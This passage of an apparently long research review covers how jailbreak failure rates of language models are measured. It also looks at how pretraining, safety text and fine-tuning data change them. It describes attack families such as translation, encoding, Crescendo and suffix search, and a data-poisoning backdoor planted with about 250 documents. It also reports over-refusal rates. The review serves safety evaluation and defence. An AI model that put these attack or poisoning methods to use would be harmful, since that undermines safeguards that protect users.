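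Even so, the strict figure is well above the 0% failure rate that all three procedures gave in the main benchmark, where the same model answered each unchanged request once. Most of the rise to 50% is probably real, because the manual reading closely matched the strict judge's results, although nobody validated that judge against independent labels.

The choice of judge also changed the ranking of attacks. Across three models, attacks that translated the request into less common languages had the highest success rate of eight attacks under the refusal-phrase check (96.0%) and the lowest under the strict judge (2.7%). On the model Vicuna, 31 of the 50 selected answers merely translated the request back into English. For an attack based on fictional scenarios, the strict judge gave the higher rate, 37.3%, while the classifier reported no successes. Without human labels, such a disagreement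 could reflect errors by either judge or two different definitions of success.

### A precise answer about old attacks

Even with a perfect judge, the choice of prompts can introduce error. A test set drawn from old kinds of attack estimates the failure rate on those kinds, and adding more of the same prompts makes the estimate more precise without extending it to new kinds. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing mismatched attack success rates to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, a comparison that adding patients would not make fair.

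The measured failure rate depends on which attacks are tested. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) re-implemented 30 published attacks and ran them against ten models, with the same benchmark of requests and the same judge. GPT-5.1 had an average failure rate of 29.5%, but the rate was 0% for six attacks and 94% for another. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, looked much safer, with an average of 9.1% and no failures under half of the attacks, but two attacks succeeded 82% and 51% of the time. A benchmark without those two attacks would have given an average of 5.0%, however many requests it contained.

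The spread also limits the precision of the average. The two high rates and the fifteen zeros alone imply a standard deviation of at least 17 points across attacks. The 30 attacks are not a random sample of the kinds people might use, but if they were, the average would have a standard error of at least 3 points even with unlimited requests per attack. A real attacker would pick the attack that works. Part of the spread may also come from the attacks' different budgets, or from some attacks' outputs being harder for the judge to label.

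Attackers can also design new attacks for a specific defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had failure rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

### Reporting a distribution over attack settings

Even a single named attack is really a family. It may have adjustable instructions, a number of rounds or a choice of encoding, and papers often report the rate for just one combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that papers should report the rate for every setting they tried, along with the mean, the best and the *union coverage*, which is the share of requests that succeed under at least one setting. They also propose a sensitivity measure,

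(best − mean)/best

which is 0 when all settings work equally well and close to 1 when the best one is exceptional. They tested two attack families on 100 HarmBench requests. In the first, another model rewrites the request over several rounds, and in the second, the request is in a code that the prompt teaches to the model.

| Attack family | Model | Settings | Mean | Best | Union coverage | Sensitivity |
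|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 0.43 |
| Rewriting | Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 0.31 |
| Encoding | Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Encoding | Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Encoding | Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0.84 |

Maple and colleagues argue that even the best rate understates what an attacker can do, because an attacker can switch settings between requests, and different settings succeed on different requests. The last row supports them. Llama appears to resist 83% of the requests if only the best rate is reported, but it resisted only 57% under every setting.

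The new mean depends on which settings the researchers include, and for Llama, 24 of the 36 settings never worked. Union coverage cannot fall as settings are added, and trying 36 settings also means making 36 attempts. The paper does not compare this with 36 attempts at the best setting, so some of the gain may come from repetition alone. False alarms from the judge could also add to the gain, though many settings had no flagged answers, which suggests that false alarms were rare on those outputs.

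The attack's budget, meaning how many attempts it gets per request, belongs in the distribution for the same reason. In one experiment on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that a fictional-scenario attack succeeded on 32% of requests and a rewriting attack on 64%. When they gave the first attack five answers per request instead of one and cut the second from five parallel searches to one, the rates became 66% and 16%. Researchers could therefore have made either attack look stronger by choosing the budget.

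### What to add to a benchmark

Adding prompts is worthwhile when sampling error is the main problem and the test set covers the right kinds of attack. This is often true when a developer wants to compare two versions of a model on known attacks, or to show that a known attack now succeeds less than one time in a thousand. The judge's false-alarm rate then has to be well below the failure rate being measured, or people have to check every flagged answer.

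Even with only 1,000 test prompts, adding human labels can reduce the standard error more than adding prompts. With the judge from the first example, a true failure rate of 2%, 1,000 test prompts and 250 random human labels, the corrected rate has a standard error of 1.9 points. Another 9,000 prompts would reduce it to 1.7, while another 750 labels would reduce it to 1.2. With 1,000 labels, though, the testers could ignore the judge and report the hand-labelled rate, which has a standard error of 0.4 points. Testers also need human labels to investigate a suspicious plateau in the failure rate. If most of the remaining "failures" turn out to be harmless, the judge's errors explain the plateau. Testers could also train a better judge, but people would still have to measure its errors on the attacks and models in the test.

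Adding new kinds of attack helps more than adding requests under the existing ones when failure rates differ widely between the kinds already in the set, as they did for GPT-OSS-120B, or when the set is older than the defence. Testers learn more about where a model is weak from ten requests under each of 100 attacks than from 1,000 requests under one attack, even though ten requests give only a very rough failure rate for each. They can then run more requests under the attacks that succeed.

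A larger attack budget makes sense when real attackers can easily retry and the model rarely fails on a single attempt, but it requires a much better judge than a single-attempt test. To keep false successes below 1% of goals over 100 independent attempts, the judge's false-alarm rate per attempt has to be under about 0.01%, and no judge described here has been shown to achieve that. It is more practical to have people read the flagged answers for each goal until they find a real failure or run out of answers.

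## What theory and image classifiers show about data and robustness

Many of the precise results on how training data affects robustness come from studies of image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Attacks on them are easy to define. The attacker may change every pixel, but only by an amount too small for a person to notice.

Clean error is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Robust error is the share of inputs that it gets wrong either unaltered or under at least one permitted alteration. Some well-known results in which more data "hurts" robust models concern only clean error.

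### Why robust learning can need more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial problem with two classes, in which every example is a list of d numbers. In the first class, each number has a typical value with a magnitude of about 1, and the second class has the same values with the opposite sign. Every number also includes bell-curve noise with a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4). With d = 10,000, the noise is on the order of 10, so a single number gives almost no information about the class. A classifier can still get a great deal of information by combining all 10,000 numbers, because most of the noise cancels out.

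One labelled example is then enough for a clean error of at most 1%. Now suppose an attacker can shift each number by up to ε, say 0.25. Each shift is much smaller than the noise, but the noise pushes the classifier's sum in random directions, while the attacker can make all 10,000 shifts push it the same way.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that a constant times ε²√d examples are enough to reduce robust error to 1%, and that with fewer than another constant times ε²√d/log d examples, the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is close to chance. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, or about 100 times as many when d is 10,000. This ratio is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because it leaves out the constants and the logarithm.

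The proof of the lower bound draws the typical values at random from a bell curve around zero. When a learner has seen only a few noisy examples, its best estimate of those values, z, is a list of numbers close to zero. Given those examples, a new member of the first class looks like a draw from a bell curve centred on z, and a new member of the second like a draw from an equally wide curve centred on −z. If no number in z is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract z from the first and add it to the second. Both curves are then centred on zero, and no classifier can tell the classes apart. With more examples, the numbers in z become too large for the attacker to cancel.

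The argument doesn't depend on the training method, so the bound holds for every learning algorithm in this model, even one with unlimited computing power. The attack doesn't depend on the classifier either.

Under this theorem, the learning curve for robust error starts with a plateau. Robust error is still near 50% when clean error has already fallen to 1%, and a developer who stopped there could easily mistake the plateau for the lowest achievable robust error.

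However, the number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the data. In the paper's second model, every number is either +1 or −1, and each class has a typical pattern of signs. Classifiers that only add up weighted numbers again need far more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 undoes any shift smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. A similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of examples needed on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

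Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on growing subsets of real images. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on attacks was right on only 47% of new images under attack, about 50 points lower than on its training images under attack. A network incapable of robust classification would have failed on the training images too. The gap therefore suggests a failure to generalise, which more data might fix, but it doesn't show how much would be needed.

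### When more data makes a robust model worse

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) compares adversarial training with ordinary training on a similar two-class problem. It measures the difference between the two resulting models' loss on clean inputs, where loss is a graded penalty rather than a count of mistakes.

In this model, adversarial training averages each input number over the examples and ignores it if the average is within ε of zero, where ε is the most an attacker can shift the number. Suppose a number's true average is 0.5 and ε is 1. With few examples, noise may push the measured average above 1, so the classifier uses the number, which helps on clean inputs. With many examples, the average settles near 0.5 and adversarial training drops the number, while ordinary training keeps it. When the attacker is this strong, the gap in clean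 loss between the two training methods grows with every added example. When ε is smaller than the true averages, the gap grows at first and then shrinks to zero.

Ignoring a number that the attacker controls is the right choice under attack, but it makes the model perform worse on ordinary inputs. That drop in performance does not mean that the model becomes easier to attack.

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, looked at the clean loss of the adversarially trained model by itself. They describe three patterns that depend on the attacker's strength. More data always lowers the loss when the attacker is weak, and eventually raises it when the attacker is strong. At intermediate strengths, the loss falls, rises for a while and then falls again as data is added.

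The in-between pattern doesn't seem to follow from the paper's training rule. If a number's true average is above ε, each added example makes training more likely to keep the number with the right sign, so clean loss should fall throughout. The strong-attacker result passes the same check, and Min and colleagues also found that more data hurt in experiments with other simple models.

Their second theoretical model concerns mistakes on clean inputs, meaning points that haven't been shifted. Points come in pairs, one just above a horizontal line and one just below it, with a different class for each. With no training examples, the classifier uses the line itself as the boundary and classifies every point correctly. When an upper point enters the training set, adversarial training lowers the boundary there far enough to protect that point from every permitted shift. If the permitted shift is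 large, the boundary also drops below the lower point of the pair, so each newly covered pair adds a mistake.

Adversarial training can also increase robust error when examples are few. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, compared it with ordinary training on small image sets, using attacks that hide part of what identifies the object. On CIFAR-10, where the attack covered a 2×2 block of pixels, adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training when examples were few and a lower one when they were plentiful. On photographs of birds, where the attacker could darken or brighten the bird, adversarial training gave a higher robust error below about 200 examples and a lower one above that.

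Clarysse and colleagues explain this by splitting robust error into clean error and susceptibility, the share of inputs on which an attack changes the answer. With 20 bird photographs, adversarial training slightly reduced susceptibility but increased clean error by more. In their theoretical model, only one of the numbers describing each input helps predict its class. Training on attacks makes that number seem less useful, so a classifier with few examples relies more on accidental patterns in the others.

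The same split shows a weakness in a common way of reporting attacks, used by Howe and colleagues, which counts only the items that a model got right before the attack. Suppose adversarial training raises a model's clean error from 5% to 30% and lowers its failure rate on the items it got right before the attack from 40% to 25%. The reported failure rate falls by 15 points, but the share of all items that the model gets right under attack also falls, from 57% to 52.5%.

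### Thirty-six ready-made image models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used six types of attack:

- random changes in colour, contrast and brightness
- overlaid circles
- overlaid grids of polygons
- objects cut out and placed on artificial backgrounds
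- noise, blur, simulated weather and similar damage
- artistic versions of the objects, such as paintings and embroidery.

Nobody tailored these alterations to a particular model, so they form a fixed attack set. Many are plainly visible, unlike the tiny shifts that the theorems cover.

The line that best fits the average failure rate, in percent, is

55.53 − 3.16·log₁₀(number of training images)

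A model with ten times as much training data fails about 3.2 percentage points less often. Over the whole range, an 18,000-fold increase in data, the trend line for the failure rate falls only from 36% to 23%. A similar line for model size falls 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

These two slopes partly measure the same thing, because developers usually train larger models on larger data sets (the correlation between model size and data size was 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once, the effect of ten times as much data shrank to 0.46 points, while the effect of a model ten times as large was still 12.5 points.

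These results don't establish that data hardly matters, because data sets weren't randomly assigned to the models, which also differ in architecture, training objective and image resolution. The largest data sets consist mostly of images scraped from the web, so they are often lower in quality. Results from models in the same family also aren't independent.

Closer comparisons suggest a larger effect. Two CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions, had nearly the same design and came from the same data-selection project. The one trained on 400 million images failed 27.1% of the time and the one trained on 2.5 billion failed 24.3% of the time, a drop of about 3.5 percentage points per tenfold increase in data. Another model's failure rate fell from 25.4% to 20.1% when its developers fine-tuned it on 14 million images as well as on a set of 1.2 million. That is about 5 points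 per tenfold increase, though the extra stage also meant more training. Two pairs are too few to establish the size of the effect. A better experiment would train one design on growing subsets of one data set, as Schmidt and colleagues did.

Curating training images for quality and variety also seems to matter. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million curated images and failed 10.3% of the time. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images failed slightly more often.

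Filtering data for quality can also remove useful variety. One CLIP model trained on 2 billion quality-filtered images did well against colour changes, but under the heaviest circle overlay it failed 87.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the model trained on 400 million images. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

This looks like a problem of coverage, and other results fit this explanation. Larger training sets helped much more against artistic versions than against noise and blur, perhaps because web images include plenty of drawings and paintings but little artificial noise. When the researchers fine-tuned an older model, ResNet50, on images with polygon overlays, its failure rate on polygons with other numbers of sides fell from 39%–47% to less than 16%. The improvement did not carry over well to overlays in new colours.

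The test itself can set a floor on the measured failure rate. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy under attack rose with data and model size but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people. No amount of training data should be expected to remove such "failures", just as it can't remove false alarms from a judge that scores a language model's responses.

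### From pixels to prompts

Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers on how training data affects robustness. The papers support the view that training a robust model takes more examples than training one that is only accurate. But most of the papers' experiments used only images, and most of their proofs used simple artificial data, so Xiong and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply elsewhere.

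The formulas of Schmidt, Chen and Min and their colleagues all depend on ε, the largest permitted shift in each number. Text has no obvious equivalent. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) point out in *Mission Impossible* that any change to a prompt is perceptible, which makes it hard to say how far an attacker may go. The factor of √d and the boundaries between weak and strong attackers therefore can't be used to predict how many examples a chatbot needs. Rounding doesn't work as a defence for text either, because rewriting a sentence leaves no small shift to undo.

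Some of the reasoning doesn't depend on a limit ε on the size of the alteration. A training set can determine how a model behaves on ordinary inputs without determining how it behaves on the inputs an attacker would choose. Training against attacks can also teach a model to ignore clues that are useful on ordinary inputs. Similarly, a chatbot might refuse harmless requests if it learns to refuse wording that attackers share with harmless users. The small-sample result of Clarysse and colleagues comes from visible alterations, so it is somewhat closer to text, but it still concerns classifiers trained on a few dozen or a few hundred images. Experiments on language models are needed to determine whether any of these effects occur in them and how large they are.

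### Can a prompt bring out any behaviour that remains?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, started from text instead. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved source, P₋, before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes α small. A prompt then changes the weights, in the same way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. If each sentence of the prompt is much more typical of P₋ than of P₊, the odds in favour of P₋ grow by a factor of about e^β per sentence, where β measures how easy the two sources are to tell apart. After n such sentences the odds are roughly

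α/(1 − α) · e^(βn)

However small α is, the exponential eventually overtakes it. The theorem covers a behaviour score that runs from −1 to +1. It guarantees that some prompt brings the model's average score to within δ of the ill-behaved source's upper limit, and that a sufficient length in sentences is

(log(1/α) + log(1/δ) + log 4)/β

Suppose α is one in a million, β is 10 and δ is 0.1. The formula gives 1.75, so two sentences are enough. If more safety training data made the unwanted behaviour another million times rarer on ordinary prompts, α would shrink by the same factor and the formula would give 3.13. The attacker would then need four sentences, only two more. Generating 1,000 answers and choosing the best-behaved one would add only 0.7 to the result.

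Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on the chat model Llama 2 13B. Since nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, they fine-tuned a copy to show an unwanted trait and used text from the copy as prompts for the original. The original's behaviour changed after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. The traits were matters of personality and opinion, such as disagreeableness, so the experiment doesn't show that detailed dangerous instructions are equally easy to obtain. In similar measurements, β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the version without safety training. The researchers conjecture from this that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

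The assumption that α is above zero is mild, because language models usually give even very unlikely text some probability. The theorem also makes stronger assumptions. P₋ has to produce bad behavior after *every* prompt, and it has to remain distinguishable from P₊ however long the text becomes, though this second condition can be relaxed somewhat. The theorem doesn't apply if safety training leaves only scattered failures, with no consistently ill-behaved source producing them.

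The theorem also shows only that a prompt exists, not that an attacker can find it. The proof samples the prompt from P₋, which attackers can't access directly. The theorem guarantees bad behaviour only in the next sentence, so a model might still stop before completing a harmful answer. It applies to a model with fixed weights and no guard classifier. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could help in theory.

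Su and colleagues answered some of these objections with a different model. They treat outputs as longer passages instead of single sentences, and they divide a prompt into a concept (the information requested) and a query (the wording around it). The attacker may change only the query. Even with this limit, they conclude that developers cannot rule out jailbreaks. But their proof assumes that the model can still produce harmful answers after safety training. Both arguments therefore assume that some harmful behaviour survives training, and neither proves that it must survive.

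Even if both arguments are correct, a measured failure rate can still fall. Su and colleagues then changed the reinforcement learning objective to favour safe answers more strongly. The resulting model failed less often on AdvBench and HarmBench than one trained in the standard way, and it scored no worse on a test of general usefulness.

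## Larger pretraining corpora

Pretraining text is by far the largest of the five kinds of data, and more of it could plausibly lower or raise the failure rate. A model trained on more text may be less easily confused by a strange prompt. It may also become capable enough to follow an elaborate attack that a weaker model could not.

### A correlation across 59 small models

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 chat models from 15 families, ranging from 135 million to 5 billion parameters. It used 70 harmful requests and 12 attack methods, one of which was to send the request unaltered. The average failure rate was above 40% for 61% of the models, and 37% of the models complied with more than half of the unaltered requests.

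The researchers then compared each model's failure rate with the number of tokens in its training text. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if models with more text always fail less, +1 if they always fail more, and about 0 if there is no trend. They did the same with the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Method | Correlation of failure rate with training tokens | Correlation of failure rate with MMLU score |
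|---|---|---|
| Plain request | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| PEZ (adds a suffix found by search) | −0.52 | −0.60 |
| Crescendo (steers a harmless conversation over several turns) | +0.14 | +0.54 |
| SimpleAdaptive (long template plus a suffix fitted to the model) | +0.15 | +0.55 |

Models with more training text failed less often on plain requests and under the PEZ attack. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on a wider range of inputs, so random characters disrupt them less. The advantage vanished under the two stronger attacks, where the correlations between training text and failure rate were small and positive. These correlations don't show that more text does harm, because with 59 independent models they would be only about one standard error from zero.

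The MMLU scores suggest why the advantage vanished. Some weak models resisted the complex attacks only because they could not follow them. The two MobiLlama models complied with 53% and 64% of plain requests but only 1% and 9% of the Crescendo attacks. Families that resisted complex attacks in this way tended to give answers that had little to do with the request. If more pretraining text makes such a model more competent, it also removes this accidental protection.

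### Makers, safety training and chance

As with the 36 image models, these correlations can't isolate the effect of the data, because the makers also chose different architectures, filters and safety training, and models in the same family aren't independent. A company that can afford to train on trillions of tokens can probably also afford more careful safety training, so the correlation with corpus size would reflect the effects of both.

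Safety training alone can produce differences as large as those between developers. A version of MiniCPM-2B with an extra stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers complied with 46% of plain requests, while the version without it complied with 19%. The amount of training text is also a poor predictor of an individual model's failure rate. Llama-3.2-3B, trained on 9 trillion tokens, had an average failure rate of 39%, while two Phi-3 Mini models trained on 3.3 trillion had rates of 33% and 37%. Wang and colleagues warn that this comparison is not a controlled test of data quality either.

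Researchers have to allow for chance even when they compare models from one project. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 25 pretraining data sets that differed in source and filtering. On each data set, they pretrained three models with a billion parameters each, using 100 billion tokens per model. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. Each of the resulting 150 models answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

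The choice of data set explained about 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, the pretraining run 32%, and the order of the safety examples 19%, though the uncertainty is large (12% to 70% for the data set). A single model's failure rate typically differed from the average for its data set by 3.4 percentage points, almost as much as the averages varied between data sets (a standard deviation of 3.5 points). Comparing two data sets using one model trained on each would have ranked them in the wrong order 23% of the time. These figures come from a judge that misses many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 53%, which a check against human labels reduced to 28%.

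Chance had an even larger effect on which attacks worked. The best of 91 attack templates stayed the best in 67% of pairs of models when only the order of the safety examples changed, but in only 27% when the models came from different pretraining runs on the same data. A prompt that nearly always succeeded against one model did so against a model from another run on the same data only 61% of the time. A developer who retrains on a larger corpus and then repeats the attacks that beat the old model may therefore see an improvement that the extra text did not cause.

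### A fixed number of poisoned documents

A controlled experiment gives a clearer answer to the narrower question of whether clean text dilutes a weakness that an attacker has planted in the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, so a successfully poisoned model produces gibberish after the trigger but otherwise writes normally.

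The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Training on 250 poisoned documents created the backdoor to a similar degree at every model size, while 100 were not enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned share of the tokens fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%, but the backdoor's effect barely changed.

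Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the extra clean text. But the effect was also similar when the amount of text varied fourfold at a fixed model size. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on poisoned examples mixed with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean ones, and the amount of clean data again made little difference. A follow-up with a 6.9-billion-parameter model and a backdoor that switched the output from English to German gave the same result for poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%.

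The sum given earlier for kinds of attack missing from the training data helps to explain why the count matters and the share doesn't. Its key term is the chance that n examples include none of a kind with share q:

(1 − q)^n ≈ e^(−nq)

The product nq is the expected number of examples of that kind. If a corpus grows twentyfold while the number of poisoned documents stays the same, q falls to a twentieth of its earlier value and nq does not change. The added clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they provide no evidence about what should follow it. Real models needed far more than one example to learn the backdoor, but the same reasoning applies whatever number is needed, provided the model doesn't forget what it learned from one poisoned document before it reaches the next.

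Models forget backdoors to some extent. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. In the main experiment, they spread the poisoned documents throughout training, so the models continued to train on them until the end.

This flat result concerns planted triggers. An ordinary jailbreak exploits what a model has learned from text that nobody tampered with, so it does not depend on a phrase planted in a few hundred documents. The pretraining backdoors also produced only gibberish or German, neither of which breaks a safety rule, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive realistic safety training. Only the fine-tuning experiment used a trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests. The results show that adding clean text does little to counter poisoned text, but they leave open whether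 a larger corpus changes the failure rate under jailbreaks.

### Languages and tokens with little training text

The same arithmetic applies to text that developers want. If a corpus grows tenfold and its mix stays the same, a language that makes up a tiny share of it gets ten times as many documents. More data of the same mix could therefore remove some weaknesses caused by scarce training text.

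More pretraining data would probably reduce failures in low-resource languages, for which little training text exists. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites an early finding that harmful prompts translated into such languages succeeded against GPT-4 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for languages with plenty of text. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, cites a 2024 study in which prompts in low-resource languages produced unsafe answers about three times as often. These figures describe older models, but the review also cites a 2026 test by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri of 12 Indic languages, in which safety declined steadily as the available text became scarcer.

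However, both general text and safety examples are scarce in these languages. A model trained on almost no text in a language can't understand a harmful request well enough to fulfil it. Wang and colleagues found that small models rarely failed on prompts in low-resource languages because they were too weak in those languages. With more text but no safety examples, a model may understand the request and comply, so adding only general text could raise the failure rate at first.

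*Minionese* cites a 2025 result that fits this account. Upadhayay and Behzadan fine-tuned a model on entirely harmless data in a new low-resource language, which undid its safety training. The language may not have been the main cause, though, since fine-tuning on harmless English data can also weaken refusals.

Researchers disagree about why safeguards fail in some languages. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, blame a shortage of matching safety data across languages. They used back-translation to build a set of 2,232 harmless and 1,239 jailbreak examples in 11 languages for a detector that screens prompts. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that models recognise harmful requests in these languages but fail to act on that recognition. If so, examples of refusals in the affected language should help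 more than general text, because the model can already identify harmful requests.

None of these findings shows how much the gap would narrow if developers added the missing text and safety examples. To separate the effects of the two shortages, researchers would have to train four versions of one model: one with extra text in the language, one with extra safety examples in that language, one with both, and one with neither.

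Rare tokens are another likely case of scarcity. Developers usually fix a model's list of tokens before pretraining, sometimes using a different sample of text, so a token can be on the list but hardly ever occur in the training text. The model represents each token as a set of numbers, which it learns mainly from the token's occurrences. If there are very few, the numbers stay close to their random starting values, and a prompt containing the token can produce erratic output. A larger corpus helps only if it contains the token. In ten times as much text, a token that occurred five times would occur about 50 times, but a token that never occurs in that kind of text would still be absent. Developers can also remove the token from the list, which requires no extra data.

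### Changing the share of safety-related text

Developers can also keep the size of the corpus roughly constant and change its contents. The obvious change is to remove harmful text, but this may backfire. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures and gave them all similar safety training. The models then refused nearly all of a standard set of harmful requests. Next, the researchers fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems, which is known to weaken refusals, and tested them again:

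| Pretraining text | Failure rate after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with the best safety score | 43.8% |
| Harmful text added in a rewritten form that explains the risks | 33.6% |
| Conversations that refuse harmful requests also added | 25.1% |
| Educational texts about morality also added | 20.0% |

The last three rows each add a new kind of text, so the improvement may come more from better coverage than from volume. The change at each step is also less certain than the total change. If these models varied from run to run as much as those of Chang and colleagues, the difference between two single models would have a standard error of about 4.9 points. Chance could then explain the apparent harm from filtering, but it is unlikely to explain the fall from 38.8% to 20.0%.

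Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation for the harm from filtering in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They kept the amount of clean text constant and added increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of abusive content, up to 25% of the corpus. The models with more 4chan text wrote more toxic text by default. But when the researchers shifted the models' internal activations away from toxicity, those pretrained on some toxic text became less toxic than those pretrained on none, up to a point. Li and colleagues propose that a network's representation of a rare concept overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, and that more examples make the representation of toxicity more distinct, so it is easier to suppress without damaging other abilities. The study measured toxic language rather than jailbreaks.

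More safety text does not reliably produce a safer model either. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the kinds of safety text developed by Maini and colleagues at the start of pretraining, after 20%, after 60% or never. Until then, the models trained only on safe text. Starting earlier meant more safety text in total, but with ordinary sampling the models that started after 20% or 60% were the safest. Against suffixes optimised for each model, the starting point made no noticeable difference under ordinary sampling, but it did matter with a search procedure that discards continuations the model itself is likely to label as unsafe. Because amount and timing changed together, the experiment can't determine the best amount for a given starting point.

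In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person reflections on a set of values to about 10% of the pretraining documents. The reflections made up 0.55% of the tokens. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on them throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and another was trained on the same reflections only in the final stage. On a mix of eight jailbreak tests, including two adaptive attacks, both models had lower failure rates than models trained without reflections. Early reflections had a clear advantage on moral dilemmas, which grew with the scale of training, but late reflections worked at least as well against jailbreaks. In a smaller experiment, reflections on only harmful or only harmless documents gave less protection than reflections on both, which suggests that variety matters.

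Over-refusal complicates comparisons between these methods. A model from Maini and colleagues' project failed less often than the small models of Minder and colleagues, but it refused 33% of harmless prompts, while the small models refused 14% to 17%. When Minder and colleagues applied their own post-training to that model's base model, the result refused 17% of harmless prompts but failed more often.

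The two projects also got different results on whether safety text in pretraining makes refusals last through later fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues found substantial protection after mathematics training. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 60,000 chemistry examples, and the failure rate on plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, with no clear benefit from early reflections. The projects differed in the type and amount of safety text and in the later training, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. When Minder and colleagues mixed 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data, the rate returned to about 2% for every model, including those with no reflections in their pretraining data.

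## More training examples of known attacks

Developers can also fine-tune a model on a larger fixed set of known attacks and safe answers. As the set grows, it tends to cover more harmful topics and attack styles and to include more harmless prompts. Doubling its size therefore doesn't show whether a change in the failure rate came from the number of examples or from these other differences.

### The Egida experiments

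In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) built a data set, Egida, to study the number of examples, their topics and their attack styles separately. They took 2,949 harmful requests from nine public collections and labelled the topics by hand. They rewrote each request in 20 attack styles, mostly using ready-made templates, which gave 61,830 prompts including the unaltered requests. The training set covered six broad topics and eleven attack styles. The test set covered three other topics, such as health, and the remaining nine styles.

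The experiments used two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Qwen 2.5, all of which their makers had already trained for safety. The researchers ran the training prompts on each model, kept those that produced an unsafe answer, and paired each with a safe answer from an unrelated model. Each model therefore had its own training set of 2,153 to 6,410 examples.

The training method, direct preference optimisation, uses both answers. For each prompt it minimises

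−log σ(β(g₊ − g₋))

Here g₊ is the increase in the log-probability of the safe answer since training began, g₋ is the same for the unsafe answer, β is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The loss falls as the model comes to favour the safe answer. Each example's effect on the model is proportional to σ(−β(g₊ − g₋)), which starts at one half and shrinks towards zero as g₊ − g₋ grows. An example that resembles ones the model has already learned therefore changes it very little.

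The research group publishes its models under the name HPAI-BSC, each with a short description called a model card. The cards, including HPAI-BSC's *Qwen2.5 72B Instruct Egida DPO* and *Qwen2.5 7B Instruct Egida DPO*, give these rates before and after full training:

| Model | Failures on unseen attacks and topics | Refusals of harmless requests | Refusals on a harder harmless set |
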